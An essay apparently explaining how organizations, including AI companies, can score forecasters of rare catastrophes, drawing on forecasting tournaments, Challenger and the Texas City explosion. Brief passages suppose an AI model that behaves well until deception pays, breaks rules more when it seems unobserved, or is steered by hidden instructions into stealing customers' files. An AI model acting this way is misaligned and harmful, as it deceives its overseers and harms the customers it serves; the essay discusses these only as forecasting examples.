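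The organizers then sorted participants by how accurate they had been about the near future and compared their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were, on the whole, about as worried as the least accurate.

This makes a strong link between measured accuracy and worry unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one. If the correlation between them were 0.25, a study of 169 people would detect it about nine times in ten. But a score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a correlation of 0.25 between true skill and worry would appear as about 0.18, and the study would detect it only about six times in ten.

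A more basic limit is that the people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. The tournament's report found that those most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If two camps give the same answers to every question that resolves, no scoring rule can tell them apart. The null result is therefore compatible with either camp being right about 2100.

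The tournament also cannot show whether experts in general are more worried than superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, while only 9% of the superforecasters had.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and should better distinguish accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

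If two forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ tenfold, a company can compare their forecasts on questions that will resolve this year before any are scored. Where those forecasts match, the scores won't show whose estimate to trust. The company should then ask both forecasters to find a nearer-term event on which their views of the danger lead to different forecasts. If they can't find one, their records have no bearing on the dispute.

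### Errors that everyone shares

Weighting helps only when at least one forecaster is nearly right. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and its experts had given it 8.6%. No weighted average of the two can exceed 8.6%. The doubled log-odds formula, which pushes pooled forecasts away from 50%, would have made the forecast worse, cutting even the experts' figure to 0.9%.

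Forecasters were still making the same mistake in 2026. Alexander reports that in the summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that on 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It also reports that in November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI model Claude.

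One surprise doesn't show that 5% was a bad forecast. But Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though he adds that some experts see no special problem. If he is right about the underestimates, using an AI forecaster as a baseline won't expose the error, because the AI underestimates progress too.

The error was common but not universal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, as did *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated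 that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July they revised this to about 75%.

Adding a few such people to the 2022 panel would probably have helped more than any reweighting of its existing members. Giving them most of the weight on questions of danger would be harder to justify. Company leaders gain from optimistic predictions about their own products, and predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting what it will do to people. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a well-known set of Kokotajlo's predictions for the years up to 2026. The technical ones held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Whether a dangerous ability leads to a catastrophe depends partly on politics and culture.

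The company could instead correct the whole panel's forecasts. If events that the panel gives a 10% chance have been happening 30% of the time, the company can treat the panel's next 10% forecast as 30%. That works for test results, which arrive in large numbers, but a correction from one field can be wrong in another. The same participants who underestimated AI overestimated green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For catastrophes, there are no outcomes from which to estimate a correction.

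A company can guard against a timing error shared by the whole panel more easily than it can score one. If the panel thinks that in two years a model will be able to help build a biological weapon, the company can have safeguards ready within one year.

### Precursors and near misses

No Shuttle had been lost before Challenger, so Feynman looked at earlier rockets, which had failed often enough to count. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

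For the main engines, he found about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. It seemed reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, that gives a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Anyone could have done this calculation before the disaster, and it makes the estimate of 1 in 100,000 look far too low.

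Predictions about precursors can also give people a track record. On several flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and the failure of such a seal destroyed Challenger. Before each launch, NASA could have asked its staff whether any seal would erode and how deeply, then checked their predictions after the flight.

But people can forecast a precursor well and still misjudge what it means. Officials noted that erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had held until it was cut a full radius deep, so they claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood the joint. The officials also had a formula for predicting the depth of erosion, fitted to past data, and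 its predictions might have earned them a respectable score until the Challenger launch.

Managers can also narrow the definition of a precursor until no event meets it. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After NASA's engine program found cracks in many blades, people there began to argue that a blade should count only if it broke completely. By that definition, as Feynman noted, no engine had yet failed. A company that scores precursors should write down its definition before it sees any, and an outsider should approve every change to it.

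The main objection to scoring people on frequent small failures is that these may have different causes from the disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later concluded that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injuries such as falls and cuts are common and easy to count, but preventing them does little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. A manager could have forecast injuries accurately without foreseeing the explosion.

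An AI company faces the same problem. Most of its small incidents will come from carelessness, such as a model misreading an instruction and sending a file to the wrong person. Carla fears a model that behaves well until deception would benefit it. As models improve, careless mistakes may become rarer while the danger she fears grows. Someone who correctly forecasts fewer incidents every year would then build a good record while being wrong about deception, the more important risk.

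One way to check a proposed precursor is to imagine eliminating it. If Carla would be just as worried after the company prevented every careless leak, leaks are not a precursor to the catastrophe she predicts. She should look for something that would change her mind, such as whether a model breaks rules more often in tests where it appears to be unobserved.

A useful precursor must also have a reasonable chance of happening. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues compare two possible steps toward nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the danger enormously, but they put its probability below 1 in 100,000. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people has a probability of perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely raise the danger. The best forecasting questions concern events somewhere between these two in both probability and effect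 on the danger.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

A catastrophe with a tiny probability may require several events in a row, each of which is likely enough for people to estimate. Suppose Ana fears that criminals will use hidden instructions to steal files from thousands of customers. For one release, she estimates:

- a 30% chance that the model has a flaw that lets hidden instructions control it;
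- if it does, a 10% chance that criminals find the flaw before the company fixes it;
- if they do, a 5% chance that they steal from thousands of customers before anyone stops them.

Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.15%. Ben can now say which step he disagrees with, and the company can score both of them on some of the steps.

Scoring will mostly test forecasters on the first question, whether a release has a flaw. Over 40 releases, Ana's figures imply about 12 flaws, of which criminals would find one or two. The last question, whether a flaw that criminals find leads to a catastrophe, would therefore arise only once or twice, and the answer would almost certainly be no. Her record would show whether she can predict flaws, but it would leave her predictions about that last step untested.

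The multiplication is also easy to get wrong. Each probability should be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, and one cause can make several steps likelier at once. If a rushed release both creates the flaw and leaves the company without working alarms, the later chances might be 30% each instead of 10% and 5%, which makes the total 2.7%, or 18 times as high. The list also covers only one route to mass theft. A company that adds up the probabilities of the routes it has thought of will get too low a number if the real danger comes from one it missed.

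To choose which steps to ask about, Karger and colleagues propose an *evidence ratio*. It measures how far an early event would separate people's forecasts of the catastrophe, relative to how much they would still disagree afterward:

evidence ratio = |average forecast if the event happens − average forecast if it does not| / average spread of forecasts within each case

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose Carla's colleagues give a catastrophe an average probability of 8% if the model deceives its testers and 2% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 percentage points. The ratio is about 6 / 2, or 3. For an irrelevant question, such as who will win the World Series, the two averages would be the same and the ratio zero.

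The ratio measures what forecasters think would change their minds, and they can all be wrong about that. If everyone at NASA had believed that erosion was harmless, a question about erosion would have scored close to zero. The ratio is useful for discarding pointless questions, but it can't show that a supposed precursor actually predicts a catastrophe.

### Asking about very small probabilities

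The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction, estimates given as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, were about a millionth of those given as percentages. One of the institute's staff guessed that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, since they are more used to probabilities or had already considered the risks.

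A company can test whether its staff have this problem by asking a random half of them for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two medians differ by a factor of 100, neither is very reliable, and a tenfold difference between Ana's and Ben's estimates may reflect only how each of them thinks about small numbers. Consistency is also easy to check. Someone who gives a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe in the next three years and 0.4% in each of those years has made a mistake, because the yearly figures imply about 1.2% over the three years.

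Karger and colleagues recommend that some questions fix the probability and ask for the quantity. Instead of asking how likely it is that more than 10,000 customers will lose files, the company could ask what number of customers has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. They also suggest practicing in simulated worlds on events with probabilities below 1%.

Simulations also let the company score forecasts against a probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. If it runs its simulated office 100,000 times and a mass theft happens in 100 of those runs, the true probability is close to 0.1%, and it can compare Ana's 1% and Ben's 0.1% directly with that figure. Luck would then have little effect on the scores, so a few dozen questions would be enough to compare the two forecasters. The scores would show who estimates small probabilities well within the simulation, but not who understands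 the dangers that the company left out of it.

A company can sometimes act without deciding whose estimate is right. If a $5 million precaution would prevent a $10 billion loss, it is worth taking whether the chance of that loss is 1%, as Ana estimates, or 0.1%, as Ben does.

### Predicting other experts' answers

If the true answer won't be known for decades, an organization can score people on how well they predict other good forecasters' answers, which it can learn soon. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and scores higher the closer they get.

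Asking people to predict what careful colleagues would say is meant to make them work out the true answer carefully themselves, but they can also agree without doing that work. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, or all copy the first figure they find online, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if one of them is known to always do the research, and the others expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure, they can win only by doing the research too.

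Karger, Monrad and their coauthors tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Participants answered ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which resolved on 30 June. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. They told one group that they would be scored against the real outcomes, another that they would be scored on how close their answers were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would be awarded at random. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where a more negative number means greater accuracy.

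| How participants expected to be scored | Best guesses only | Full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Against the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Against the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People scored against the superforecasters and people scored against reality made about equally accurate best guesses. The first group did slightly worse on full ranges, but both groups clearly beat the unscored people there.

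This shows that the method can get people to put effort into their forecasts, which is valuable when the real answer isn't available to score them. It doesn't show that the method produces accurate forecasts of catastrophes. The questions resolved within a month and covered topics with plenty of data, so a careful person could expect other careful people to be about right. On a question about the year 2100, careful people may agree with each other and still be wrong.

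Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster believed AI had a 40% chance of winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. To do well under reciprocal scoring, the forecaster would have had to hide that belief and predict the superforecasters' answer of 2.3%. The method would have rewarded the shared error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and they call such scores a silver standard that people should treat with caution.

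The same doubt applies to a result from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Better judges may see less danger, or the result may reflect who was on the panel. Strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were, and people often find it easier to predict a group that thinks as they do. In a panel made up mostly of worried people, the most worried might have predicted the others' views best.

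Like other scores that reward agreement, reciprocal scoring penalizes an engineer for reporting an estimate based on private information. Suppose Ana has read a log file that raises her estimate from 5% to 30%. If she thinks the other team will probably miss the file, she will expect to score best by answering close to 5%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the file, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. A company's teams will be much smaller. With five people, the chance is 59%, and Ana's best answer is about 15%, half her real estimate.

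A related proposal would encourage her to share the file instead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest scoring an explanation by how much it improves the forecasts of the people who read it:

persuasiveness = average of (reader's Brier score before reading − reader's Brier score after)

Suppose Ana's colleagues give a 10% chance that an audit will catch the model sending out a file. She shows them the log, and they raise their estimate to 40%. Ana is scored on how much their Brier scores change. If the audit catches it, their scores improve from 0.81 to 0.36 and she gains 0.45. If it doesn't, their scores worsen from 0.01 to 0.16 and she loses 0.15. She gains nothing by keeping the evidence to herself, and she loses points if she alarms people without cause.

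This again requires a real outcome, so it can't settle a dispute about extinction. It could still reward people for explaining precursors well, and they would get their scores from an audit within weeks.
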